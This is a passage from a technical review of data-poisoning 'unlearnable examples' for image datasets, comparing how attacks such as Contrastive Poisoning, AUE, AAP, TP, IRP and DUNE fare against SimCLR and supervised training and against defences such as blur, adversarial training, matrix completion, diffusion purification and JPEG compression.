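This assumption is reasonable for a hospital that releases an unusual collection of pathology slides, since a collector may have no comparable labelled slides. It is less convincing for ordinary objects, because a collector can photograph a few hundred cats and trucks or take images of them from an older public dataset. Even for faces, some photographs may have been online before their owner began to protect them.

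A probe also needs far less data to train than an encoder. For ten classes and the 512 features of a ResNet-18, it has only 5,130 parameters. According to Lu and colleagues, practitioners commonly pretrain an encoder on cheap unlabelled data and then train a linear layer with a limited number of labels.

Measuring worst-case accuracy requires a few clean labelled images for picking the best model, and the collector could use the same images to train a probe. Without such images, the collector would have to compare models on held-out poisoned images, where a model that relies on the noise can do very well. The collector might then choose a model that does poorly on clean images, in which case worst-case accuracy understates the protection.

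The clean probe of He, Zha and Katabi is instead too generous to the victim, because it assumes access to clean, labelled versions of the whole training set. A victim who had those would have no reason to train on the poisoned versions. The result is best read as a measure of feature quality, which matters most to victims who reuse the encoder for other tasks.

Many real collectors probably fall between these extremes, with a small clean set and a large protected one. Neither group measured how accuracy rises with the number of clean images available to the probe, which could determine whether AUE and AAP are useful. An owner who cannot rule out a clean probe has more reason to choose TUE, which held SimCLR to about 48% accuracy and kept most of its effect with either probe. However, other contrastive methods can get around some versions of TUE.

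### How much of the training set carries the poison

Most published results assume that the attacker poisons every image. When some images are clean, the victim can learn from those, so high accuracy doesn't show whether the poisoned images helped, did nothing or caused harm. A useful comparison is a victim who trains only on the clean images.

He, Zha and Katabi made this comparison for SimCLR on CIFAR-10. Accuracies are in per cent:

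| Share poisoned | Clean remainder only | With sample-wise poison added | With class-wise poison added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 44.9 | 68.0 |
| 90% | 70.6 | 59.1 | 76.5 |
| 80% | 78.6 | 72.2 | 80.7 |
| 50% | 85.2 | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| 20% | 87.9 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| 10% | 89.2 | 88.6 | 89.6 |
| 5% | 89.5 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

Sample-wise poison does active harm only when it covers most of the dataset. Adding the poisoned images lowers the victim's score by 11.5 points when they make up 90% of the dataset, 6.4 points at 80%, and only 1.5 points at 50%. At 20% or less, the differences are too small and inconsistent to be meaningful.

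At every poisoned share below 100%, the victim does better with the class-wise poisoned images than without them. At 90%, they add 5.9 points, more than a quarter of the 21.2 points the same images would have added if clean.

Whether poisoning succeeds depends on its purpose. A saboteur wants the victim to end up worse off than without the poisoned images, so sample-wise poison is nearly useless for sabotage when it covers half the dataset. A data owner may only want the protected images to be worthless to the collector. When 20% of the images are poisoned, SimCLR reaches 88.1% accuracy, compared with 87.9% without those images and 91.8% if they were clean. This fails as sabotage but protects the images, because the collector gains almost nothing from them.

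He, Zha and Katabi present the gradual decline as an advantage, because earlier poisons lost their effect quickly once some of the data was clean. The attacks that avoid a contrastive loss do appear to have this weakness. Wang and colleagues left small parts of CIFAR-10 unprotected and measured the following accuracies, in per cent:

| Attack | Victim | All images poisoned | 95% poisoned | 90% poisoned | 80% poisoned |
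|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUE | Supervised | 18.9 | 75.6 | 82.2 | 87.6 |
| AUE | SimCLR | 52.4 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 79.7 |
| AAP, targeted | Supervised | 9.2 | 82.1 | 86.6 | 89.8 |
| AAP, targeted | SimCLR | 39.1 | 76.8 | 82.1 | 85.5 |
| AAP, untargeted | Supervised | 29.7 | 84.2 | 89.2 | 91.2 |
| AAP, untargeted | SimCLR | 32.3 | 74.2 | 79.9 | 83.9 |

When 5% of the images (2,500) are clean, SimCLR's accuracy on AUE rises from 52.4% to 69.7%, and supervised accuracy rises much more, from 18.9% to 75.6%. The ranking of the attacks also reverses if the collector can choose between supervised learning and SimCLR. Untargeted AAP is the strongest attack when the whole dataset is protected, with an accuracy of 32.3%, and the weakest when 95% of it is protected, with 84.2%, while AUE goes from weakest to strongest.

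Wang and colleagues did not report results for the clean remainder alone. The baseline of He, Zha and Katabi is a rough substitute, since SimCLR's accuracy on fully clean data was similar in both studies. With 90% of the images poisoned, SimCLR exceeded the 70.6% baseline by about four points on AUE and by 9 to 12 points on AAP. The poisoned images therefore probably still helped the collector, whereas sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning was harmful when the same share of images was poisoned.

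The type of probe may contribute to this contrast. In the tests with AUE and AAP, clean images were presumably included in the training data of both the encoder and the probe, so the probe was trained on partly clean data. A clean probe helps most against these two attacks. In the tests with Contrastive Poisoning, the probe was always trained on clean data, and only the encoder's data changed.

Liu and colleagues found a similar split between training methods when they varied the share of images poisoned with the 2023 version of TP. Accuracy rose sharply under supervised learning, supervised contrastive learning and FixMatch as soon as some images were clean, while the poison's effect on SimCLR and SimSiam faded more slowly. FixMatch outperformed training on clean data alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that the clean images in FixMatch's unlabelled data make up for the poisoned ones.

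Active harm at lower shares seems possible against supervised learning. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, designed a poison for mixed datasets. It raises the Bayes error, the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have because the classes overlap. The method estimates how likely each class is for an image from the labels of its neighbours in a network's feature space, weighting closer neighbours more. It then adjusts the images, within 8/255, to make the most likely class less certain.

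A supervised network trained only on a clean half of CIFAR-10 reached 91.2% accuracy. Adding the other half with error-minimising noise raised this to 92.5%, but adding it with the new noise lowered it to 69.7%. The new noise was weaker when the whole dataset was poisoned, leaving accuracy at 28.1%, compared with 20.5% for error-minimising noise. The accompanying proof guarantees only that the estimated overlap in the training data will not decrease, and does not limit accuracy on clean test images. Zhang and colleagues did not test the noise on contrastive learning, so it is unknown whether overlapping classes would disturb an encoder that never uses labels.

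### How strong the noise is

Nearly all the main results use a limit of 8/255, and smaller limits weaken the attacks on contrastive learning considerably. The table combines Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests of AUE and AAP with Liu and colleagues' tests of TP. Accuracies are in per cent, and a dash marks a limit that the group did not report.

| Attack | Victim | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
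|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUE | Supervised | 34.5 | 28.5 | 26.8 | 18.9 | – |
| AUE | SimCLR | 84.8 | 70.1 | 59.4 | 52.4 | – |
| AAP, targeted | Supervised | 50.7 | 19.7 | 12.3 | 9.2 | – |
| AAP, targeted | SimCLR | 87.0 | 66.6 | 51.1 | 39.1 | – |
| AAP, untargeted | Supervised | 75.6 | 58.5 | 44.2 | 29.7 | – |
| AAP, untargeted | SimCLR | 87.1 | 59.8 | 43.0 | 32.3 | – |
| TP, 2023 version | Supervised | – | 31.8 | – | 9.0 | 6.8 |
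| TP, 2023 version | SimCLR | – | 51.9 | – | 28.4 | 26.7 |

At 2/255, AUE still holds supervised accuracy to 34.5%, but SimCLR reaches 84.8%. An owner who tested noise this faint only against supervised learning would think the images were well protected. A plausible reason is that a supervised network can rely on a weak cue that agrees with the label, while the augmentations in contrastive training can obscure it.

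Doubling TP's noise limit from the usual 8/255 to 16/255 made the noise more visible but added little protection. Worst-case accuracy over the five training methods fell from 62.1% at 4/255 to 32.6% at 8/255, but only to 28.1% at 16/255. SimSiam's accuracy even rose from 17.1% at 8/255 to 23.0% at 16/255.

At 4/255, SimCLR's accuracy was lower with TP than with AUE or either version of AAP. These results come from two laboratories, but their measurements of SimCLR's accuracy with TP at 8/255 were fairly close. Liu and colleagues measured 28.4%, and Wang and colleagues measured 31.4%. An owner who wants fainter noise might therefore do better with TP against SimCLR, though TP was noticeably weaker against BYOL at full strength.

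### Conflicting results between studies

Different groups agree closely on poisons that fail. Their results for SimCLR on error-minimising noise all lie between about 88% and 91%. They agree much less on poisons that work. The table shows three conflicts, with accuracies in per cent. A dash means the study has no corresponding result.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | He, Zha and Katabi | Wang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues, 2023 |
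|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial poisoning, SimCLR victim | 81.5 | 48.4 | 60.3 |
| TP made with SimCLR, MoCo victim | – | 54.1 | 28.1 |
| TUE, supervised victim | – | 10.6 | 29.4 |

For adversarial poisoning, the type of probe probably explains much of the gap between 81.5% and 48.4%. The victims' training settings do not explain it, because all three groups trained SimCLR for 1,000 passes with a learning rate and temperature of 0.5, and trained the probe for 100 passes. The noise was also effective in every case, reducing supervised accuracy to between 6.9% and 9.5%.

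The result of Liu and colleagues is 12 points higher than that of Wang and colleagues, and the gap remains unexplained. The probe does not account for it, because both groups assume a victim who has only poisoned data, which implies a poisoned probe in both cases. Liu and colleagues also did not measure consistently higher accuracies. Under Contrastive Poisoning made with SimCLR, their SimCLR victim reached 33.2%, compared with 38.7% in the other study.

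The disagreement about TP is larger. The two groups' results for a SimCLR victim differ by only three points, but Wang and colleagues measured almost twice the accuracy that Liu and colleagues did for a MoCo victim. They also measured much higher accuracy for a SimSiam victim, at 30.7% compared with 17.1%. Liu and colleagues list no training settings for their MoCo victim, so the two groups' settings may have differed.

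This conflict matters to a collector who hopes a momentum encoder will resist TP. Wang and colleagues' results suggest it helps, since MoCo and BYOL were the two most accurate methods under poisoning. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, MoCo did no better than SimCLR.

The contrastive method used to make the noise is unlikely to explain the difference in TUE results, because all three versions held supervised accuracy to between 9.9% and 10.6% in the tests of Wang and colleagues. Liu and colleagues trained the supervised victims for 100 passes at a learning rate of 0.1, whereas Wang and colleagues used 200 passes and a rate of 0.5. But the shorter training gave lower accuracies on adversarial poisoning and TP, so it does not weaken poisons in general.

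Wang and colleagues measured a supervised accuracy of 11.0% on CIFAR-10 for Contrastive Poisoning made with BYOL, which looks like a result for class-wise noise. Their CIFAR-100 test adds to the suspicion, because noise made with BYOL did not cause a similar drop there. Supervised accuracy was 74.7%, close to the 77.4% for clean data.

However, Wang and colleagues state that they focus on sample-wise attacks, and their description includes no exception for BYOL. The class-wise explanation is therefore a guess. Wang and colleagues have released their code, so another group could settle the question by running the supervised test on both variants.

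The ranking of the joint attacks depends on which type of noise held supervised accuracy to 11.0%. If it was sample-wise noise made with BYOL, the attack's worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be 41.8%, slightly better protection than targeted AAP provides. It would also need no labels, unlike every attack designed to defeat both supervised and contrastive training. If it was class-wise noise, the attack needs labels.

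## Defence trials: augmentation, adversarial training and image reconstruction

Most published accuracies for poisoned data were measured by training on the images exactly as released. A collector who suspects a poison can process the images first, change the training procedure, or rebuild the images with a generative model. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) sorts defences into these three groups. It notes that processing takes little computation but is unreliable across poisons, that modified training takes more computation and lowers accuracy, and that generative models restore images well but need auxiliary data.

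He, Zha and Katabi ran the first defence trials on poisoned contrastive learning. They made Contrastive Poisoning noise for CIFAR-10, trained SimCLR with one defence at a time and fitted a clean probe. The resulting accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Defence | Sample-wise poison | Class-wise poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 68.9 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 8/255 | 54.1 | 90.3 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 64/255 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
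| Gaussian blur, 3×3 pixels | 47.8 | 87.9 |
| Gaussian blur, 15×15 pixels | 59.7 | 62.0 |
| Cutout | 47.7 | 75.0 |
| Adversarial contrastive training | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| Matrix completion | 85.6 | 88.2 |

Without poison or defence, SimCLR reached 91.8%.

### Noise, blur and cutout

The simplest defences add another augmentation to those SimCLR already applies. Random noise changes every colour value by a random amount, and Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Cutout blanks out one square, in this trial 16×16 pixels, or a quarter of the image. The poison on the rest remains, which probably explains why cutout helps so little.

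Weak random noise restores almost all the accuracy lost to the class-wise poison, but raises accuracy under the sample-wise poison by only nine points. He, Zha and Katabi report that class-wise poison is much more sensitive to defences than sample-wise poison, but do not explain why.

The class-wise pattern remains easy to find in principle after the noise is added, so the noise does not simply hide it. If a poison raises or lowers each of an image's 3,072 colour values by 8 steps, a detector built with the pattern can add up these changes with the right signs and get a total of about 24,600. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8 steps changes this total by only about 440. Sample-wise noise also remains easy to find in principle.

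A more likely reason is that the class-wise pattern is less useful to SimCLR because it doesn't help distinguish images of the same class. If random noise makes the pattern slightly harder to use, learning the image content may become the easier way to lower the loss. A sample-wise pattern can be used to distinguish an image from all the others, so it is more useful for the encoder to keep relying on it.

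The shape of the noise may matter too. Class-wise noise has regular, chessboard-like patterns, and a small blur can erase these. If a blur weights three neighbouring pixels by ¼, ½ and ¼, a pattern that alternates between +8 and −8 at every pixel becomes

$$\tfrac14(-8) + \tfrac12(8) + \tfrac14(-8) = 0$$

This fits the result for the 3×3 blur, which raised accuracy to 87.9% on the class-wise poison but only 47.8% on the sample-wise one. Sample-wise noise has far more free values and is less regular, so it may contain several cues, some of which remain after the blur.

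Stronger processing also damages the images. Raising the standard deviation of the noise from 8/255 to 64/255 improved accuracy on the sample-wise poison by almost 20 points but lowered it by 17 points on the class-wise poison. Both ended at 73.6%, which suggests that the noise overwhelmed the poison and that the remaining loss of accuracy came mostly from the noise. Adding the same noise to clean images would have tested this. The 15×15 blur covers almost half the width of a CIFAR-10 image and left accuracy on the class-wise poison lower than with no defence.

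A collector usually doesn't know which form of poison the images contain, so strong noise is the safest of these simple defences. However, it leaves accuracy 18 points below the clean result.

### Adversarial contrastive training

Adversarial training prepares a model for small, harmful changes to its input. At each step, an inner search finds the change $\eta$ that raises the loss most, and the model then trains on the changed image. A basic contrastive version solves

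$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(f_\theta;\ t_1(x')+\eta,\ t_2(x')\big)\Big]$$

where $x'$ is a released image and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are random augmentations.

The clean image differs from the poisoned one by at most 8/255 per colour value. If the encoder gives similar features to all images within that distance, it must give the clean image nearly the same features as the poisoned one. Good performance on the poisoned training set should then carry over to clean test images. The argument is not exact for contrastive learning, because augmentation can enlarge the poison. For example, brightening an image by a factor of 1.5 turns a change of 8 steps into 12, which is outside the range that the search covers.

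He, Zha and Katabi used AdvCL, a more elaborate method that also trains on the fine detail of each image and on labels it generates. It reached 79.3% accuracy on the sample-wise poison and 82.3% on the class-wise one. Its accuracy varied much less between the two poisons than that of noise or blur, but was still about ten points below clean training.

Much of that shortfall probably comes from the defence. An encoder that ignores every change of up to 8/255 must also ignore real details that are equally faint. The resulting loss of accuracy can be large in supervised learning. *ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports 93.4% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 79.4% with adversarial training at the usual limit of 8/255. Huang, Styborski and colleagues found a smaller drop with half that limit, from 93.9% to 89.6%. A collector could therefore gain accuracy by using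 a lower limit, but the encoder would then be robust to only part of the poison.

Results under different poisons also suggest an upper limit on accuracy with adversarial contrastive training. Wang and colleagues tested it against five other poisons and measured accuracies between 77.5% and 80.9%, although accuracy without the defence ranged from 32.3% to 52.4%. They also call the method AdvCL but cite an earlier version. Neither group reports the method's accuracy on clean images, which would show how much of the remaining drop in accuracy the poison causes.

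The inner search also slows training. With ten search steps, the number Huang, Styborski and colleagues used for supervised classifiers, each training update needs about eleven passes through the network instead of one. A SimCLR run that normally takes eight to ten hours would then take around four days.

### Matrix completion

He, Zha and Katabi proposed a new defence, matrix completion, which gave the best result on the sample-wise poison. The defence deletes random pixels and estimates them from the rest of the image. It does this with universal singular value thresholding (USVT), a method Chatterjee published in 2015 for recovering a table of numbers from incomplete and noisy entries.

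An image is a table of pixel values, so it can be written as a sum of layers:

$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each layer combines one vertical profile $u_i$ with one horizontal profile $v_i$, both of length 1. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the layer's strength, and the layers run from strongest to weakest. Broad shapes and shading tend to appear in the first few layers, and irregular detail is spread over many weak ones.

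The defence has four steps:

1. Delete each pixel with a probability of 25% and put zero in its place.
2. Compute the singular values of the incomplete image.
3. Discard the smaller half of them, together with their layers.
4. Add up the remaining layers, and scale the result to make up for the deleted pixels.

A small example shows what discarding layers can do. Take a 4×4 patch with a uniform value of 100, and add a checkerboard of +8 and −8:

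$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 108 & 92 & 108 & 92 \\ 92 & 108 & 92 & 108 \\ 108 & 92 & 108 & 92 \\ 92 & 108 & 92 & 108 \end{pmatrix}$$

This patch has two layers. The uniform part has a singular value of $100 \times 4 = 400$, the checkerboard has one of $8 \times 4 = 32$, and the other two singular values are zero. Keeping only the first layer removes the checkerboard and returns a uniform patch of 100. Keeping two layers returns the poisoned patch unchanged.

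Discarding half of the four singular values leaves two, so this step alone would not remove the checkerboard, which makes the random deletion important. On a uniform 32×32 image with the same values, the singular values are 3,200 and 256. Deleting a quarter of the pixels reduces them to about 2,400 and 192 on average, but the random gaps add singular values of up to about 490. The checkerboard no longer forms a distinct layer because this stronger random pattern mixes with it. The pattern changes with every deletion, so an encoder cannot rely on two views of an image containing the same noise.

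The same calculation suggests that the reconstructed image remains quite noisy, because half of the layers are kept and many of those come from the gaps. Part of the benefit may therefore come from added randomness rather than from recovering the original image. He, Zha and Katabi tested random noise at only two strengths, one very weak and one very strong, and did not test deletion without reconstruction, so it is unclear how much the reconstruction contributes.

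Matrix completion reached 85.6% on the sample-wise poison and 88.2% on the class-wise one, about six points more than adversarial training in both cases. Weak random noise did slightly better against the class-wise poison, at 90.3%, but failed against the sample-wise one. For a collector who doesn't know which poison was used, matrix completion is clearly the best option in this trial.

### Where the idea came from

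The method adapts ME-Net, which Yang and colleagues designed to protect trained classifiers from adversarial examples. They reasoned that adversarial noise depends on a particular local structure, which random deletion would destroy. Deletion alone would damage the image just as badly, so they added a step to reconstruct its overall structure.

Reconstruction works only if a few layers can describe most of an image. Yang and colleagues checked this by counting how many singular values accounted for 90% of an image's energy, the sum of its squared pixel values. Fewer than five of the 32 values were enough for the vast majority of CIFAR-10 images, and about ten of 64 were enough for Tiny-ImageNet images, which are twice as wide.

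ME-Net applies ten random masks to each training image, removing a different share of pixels each time, and trains the classifier on the ten reconstructions. It masks and reconstructs each test image once. When attackers made adversarial examples on a separate copy of an undefended network, an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to zero, while ME-Net's was 91.3%. ME-Net raised accuracy on clean images from 93.4% to 94.9%, whereas adversarial training lowered it by 14 points. Preserving accuracy on clean images may be the main advantage of matrix completion for a collector, though this result comes from supervised learning with fewer pixels deleted.

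Yang and colleagues mostly reconstructed images with nuclear norm minimisation, which is slower than USVT. Replacing it with USVT lowered accuracy by about one or two points under attack and made no difference on clean images. USVT's speed makes it a sensible choice for contrastive learning, which needs new views of every image in each of hundreds of passes over the data.

ME-Net was much weaker against attackers who knew about it. Its accuracy fell from 91.3% to 40.8% when they could approximate gradients through the reconstruction. Other defences that only processed the image reached only 0% to 9%. But ME-Net's designers ran these tests themselves, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined ME-Net partly because attackers had already broken several defences that used similar random processing.

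### Blur, adversarial training and diffusion against AUE and AAP

Wang and colleagues tested five defences on SimCLR with their own attacks, AUE and AAP, and with two older ones. They used poisoned CIFAR-10 images and their usual poisoned probes. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Defence | Adversarial poisoning, targeted | TUE, made with SimCLR | AUE | AAP, targeted | AAP, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
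| None | 48.4 | 48.1 | 52.4 | 39.1 | 32.3 |
| Cutout, 8×8 pixels | 49.2 | 49.6 | 51.8 | 37.9 | 31.8 |
| Random noise | 66.4 | 70.0 | 60.5 | 62.4 | 48.0 |
| Gaussian blur, 3×3 pixels | 75.5 | 79.3 | 69.1 | 76.7 | 78.9 |
| Adversarial contrastive training | 78.8 | 80.1 | 80.9 | 78.4 | 77.5 |
| AVATAR | 81.1 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 79.9 |

The small blur raised accuracy on untargeted AAP by almost 47 points. Untargeted AAP fell from the strongest of the five attacks to the second weakest, while AUE rose from the weakest to the strongest. An owner who expects even this basic processing should therefore prefer AUE to AAP.

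A blur of the same size added only three points against sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning. The two groups used different probes, which may explain part of the difference. AUE and AAP leave useful features in the encoder but mislead a poisoned probe, so a defence can help by making clean and poisoned images look more alike. In the trial by He, Zha and Katabi, the probe was clean, and the defence had to repair the encoder. The 80–83% for AVATAR and the 86–88% for matrix completion are therefore not directly comparable.

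AVATAR uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. The collector adds enough noise to each protected image to mask the poison, then uses the model to remove the noise. The model fills in the lost detail with detail typical of its training images. Too little added noise would leave some of the poison, while too much would cause the model to replace parts of the real picture.

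This defence gave the best result against all five poisons, but it needs a diffusion model trained on similar images. A collector can probably find one for everyday objects, but there may be none for an unusual collection such as pathology slides. A collector with enough clean slides to train one would have less need for the protected slides.

### Compression and UEraser

Researchers developed most other defences for supervised learning. Image Shortcut Squeezing (ISS) uses JPEG compression and greyscale conversion. Strong JPEG compression discards fine detail, including much of the high-frequency noise in a poison. Greyscale conversion removes the colour differences that low-frequency poisons often depend on.

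UEraser instead makes the augmentation adversarial. It makes several heavily altered versions of each image, using transformations drawn from three families, and trains on the version with the highest loss. The idea is that the shortcut probably no longer works in a version with a high loss. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) note in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* that UEraser needs 200 passes over CIFAR-10 instead of 30.

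Wang and colleagues also tested these methods with supervised victims. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Defence | Adversarial poisoning, targeted | TUE, made with SimCLR | AUE | AAP, targeted | AAP, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 10.6 | 18.9 | 9.2 | 29.7 |
| Greyscale | 11.4 | 28.0 | 18.2 | 9.1 | 23.8 |
| JPEG | 84.6 | 82.1 | 84.9 | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| UEraser | 68.0 | 92.7 | 63.2 | 64.7 | 81.8 |
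| UEraser, strongest version | 80.2 | 93.2 | 72.8 | 79.5 | 85.8 |
| Adversarial training | 81.0 | 81.7 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 79.6 |
| AVATAR | 87.7 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 88.0 | 86.6 |

These results greatly weaken the case for the joint attacks on CIFAR-10. Without defences, worst-case accuracy on AUE and AAP lay between 35.5% and 58.2%. A collector who also tries the defences in the table can reach 85.0% on AUE, 88.0% on targeted AAP and 86.6% on untargeted AAP. Training on clean data reached 95.5%, so the protection still lowers accuracy by 8 to 11 points, but the model is now usable. AVATAR was at least as effective with supervised learning as with SimCLR, so a collector who can purify the images has little reason to switch to contrastive training.

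JPEG compression is almost as effective and far simpler. Websites also routinely compress and resize images, and Zhang and colleagues consider surviving these operations a basic requirement for a protective perturbation. A poison could therefore weaken before the images reach a collector, even if the collector doesn't know about it.

Compression also limits the accuracy a model can reach. When Huang, Styborski and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression and greyscale conversion to clean CIFAR-10 images, supervised accuracy fell from 93.9% to 82.4%. The same combination was less dependable on larger images. On ImageNet-100, it restored accuracy to 67.5% under robust error-minimising noise, close to its 71.6% on clean images, but only to 33.7% under linearly separable patterns with twice the usual noise limit. The defence trials on SimCLR all used CIFAR-10, so their results may not hold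 for larger images either.

Supervised defences have continued to improve. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports that D-VAE, which reconstructs images with a variational autoencoder, restores accuracy to between 91.2% and 91.8% on error-minimising noise, linearly separable patterns and autoregressive noise. Accuracy on clean images is 93.3%. SimCLR already resists these three poisons, so testing D-VAE against Contrastive Poisoning or AUE would be more useful for contrastive learning.

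Dang and colleagues replace UEraser's random draws with a gradient-based search. They first train a classifier on the protected images so that it learns the shortcut, then look for the combination of up to 18 image operations that most increases the classifier's loss. Their method reached 80.0% on error-minimising noise, compared with 77.3% for random combinations of the same operations. It did worse than random combinations on two poisons not seen during the search. The search uses a classification loss, so a collector without labels would need a new objective.

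*APBench* (2024), a public benchmark of availability attacks and defences, makes some of the missing comparisons easy to run. Its code can apply JPEG, greyscale, UEraser and AVATAR to SimCLR and MoCo victim models under Contrastive Poisoning and TUE. The benchmark's general conclusion from eleven attacks is that existing methods do not protect privacy adequately.

### Poisons made to withstand a defence

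An owner can anticipate a defence by including it while making the noise, as AUE does with greyscale conversion. Robust error-minimising noise does the same for adversarial training. It adds an inner search to the original objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_u}\ \max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_a}\ \mathcal{L}(F(x+\delta+\eta;\theta), y)$$

Robust error-minimising noise $\delta$ must keep the loss low even after the victim adds the worst change $\eta$. Under adversarial training with a limit of 4/255, Huang, Styborski and colleagues measured 34.5% accuracy on this noise and 89.3% on ordinary error-minimising noise. But the robust version barely harms SimCLR, so withstanding adversarial training did not make it effective against contrastive training. Contrastive Poisoning, TUE, TP, AUE and AAP all lack the search for the worst $\eta$, which may be one reason why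 adversarial contrastive training works against the ones tested by Wang and colleagues and by He, Zha and Katabi.

Imperfect Restoration Poisoning (IRP) comes closer to resisting both. For each class, the owner blurs the images with a random CUDA filter, then fits a second filter to restore the original pixels as closely as possible. The restoration is never perfect and leaves fine traces that differ between classes. The filters act on the whole image, so the traces are hard to remove by cropping or covering part of it.

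Huang, Styborski and colleagues tested IRP with SimCLR and, separately, with five defences for supervised learning. Accuracies on clean test images, in per cent, were:

| Training method | CUDA, CIFAR-10 | IRP, CIFAR-10 | CUDA, ImageNet-100 | IRP, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no defence | 21.9 | 10.4 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Supervised, cutout | 23.5 | 10.9 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| Supervised, CutMix | 24.0 | 15.2 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
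| Supervised, Mixup | 21.8 | 16.0 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Supervised, JPEG and greyscale | 21.9 | 29.4 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Supervised, adversarial training | 48.6 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 22.1 |
| SimCLR, no added defence | 66.6 | 43.2 | 26.1 | 9.3 |

CutMix pastes part of one training image into another, and Mixup blends two images. Neither helps much, and compression doesn't either. On CIFAR-10, contrastive training was the collector's best option against IRP, but it reached only 43.2% accuracy. On ImageNet-100, MoCo v3, SimSiam and BYOL did about as badly as SimCLR, with accuracies between 7.8% and 11.6%.

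These are the strongest results for any poison that researchers have tested against both contrastive learning and a range of defences, but the trials did not combine contrastive learning with the defences. A collector might do better by adding blur, adversarial training or purification to SimCLR, as with AUE and AAP. A defence designed for filtered images could also work, such as COIN, which applies random matrix transformations to each image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* that COIN raised supervised accuracy on CUDA from 25.5% to 72.0%. That result may not carry over to IRP, which also uses filters but leaves more complicated traces.

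Wang, Zhang and colleagues designed a poison, DUNE, to survive seven defences. It combines ordinary noise of up to 8/255 with a constant shift in red, green and blue that is the same for every image of a class. JPEG removes much of the noise but preserves the average colour, while greyscale conversion weakens the colour shift but leaves much of the noise. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, JPEG restored supervised accuracy to 80.7% when the poison was only noise, and greyscale restored it to 70.9% when the poison was only the colour shift. When the poison combined both and was made using several networks, accuracy reached only 31.2% with JPEG and 11.9% with greyscale.

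No single defence raised a ResNet-18 classifier's accuracy above 57.5% on DUNE. A collector who knows how the poison works can do better by normalising the colours of each image, which removes most of a constant shift. Normalisation followed by JPEG compression raised accuracy to 68.0%.

DUNE's designers tested it mainly on supervised classification. In their one test of image–text retrieval, on Flickr8k, DUNE reduced the share of searches that found the right caption among the first ten results from 22.7% to 13.9%, and JPEG compression raised it only to 15.6%. But plain error-minimising noise had reduced the same measure to 13.8% in earlier experiments by Liu, Jia and colleagues. DUNE might be less robust against SimCLR, whose colour distortion randomly changes the average colour of every view. Its noise resembles adversarial poisoning made with several networks. That kind of poisoning does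 harm SimCLR, but blur is quite effective against it.

Zhu and colleagues tested A-MI-UE, a noise made with contrastive augmentation, on SimCLR, but that experiment used ordinary training with no additional defence.

Matrix completion has not been tested in a comparable way. He, Zha and Katabi tested it only against noise that was not designed to counter it, and Wang and colleagues did not test it. An attacker could include matrix completion among the augmentations used to generate Contrastive Poisoning noise. This would mean deleting random pixels, reconstructing each view and backpropagating through the reconstruction. If exact gradients are unstable, the attacker could approximate them, as in the attacks on ME-Net.

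An attacker could also place the noise in the image's strongest layers, which thresholding keeps. Yang and colleagues tried a similar restriction when they attacked ME-Net, and it weakened the attack, leaving accuracy at 64.9% compared with 40.8% when the noise could take any form. A poison confined to those layers might also be less effective, since fewer patterns would be available. But a poison only has to provide an easy cue during training, which could require less freedom than fooling a finished classifier. DUNE's colour shift already has a suitable form, because adding a constant to an image adds just one layer, which usually overlaps with the strongest one. The shift would probably survive matrix completion, though SimCLR's colour distortion might still obscure it.
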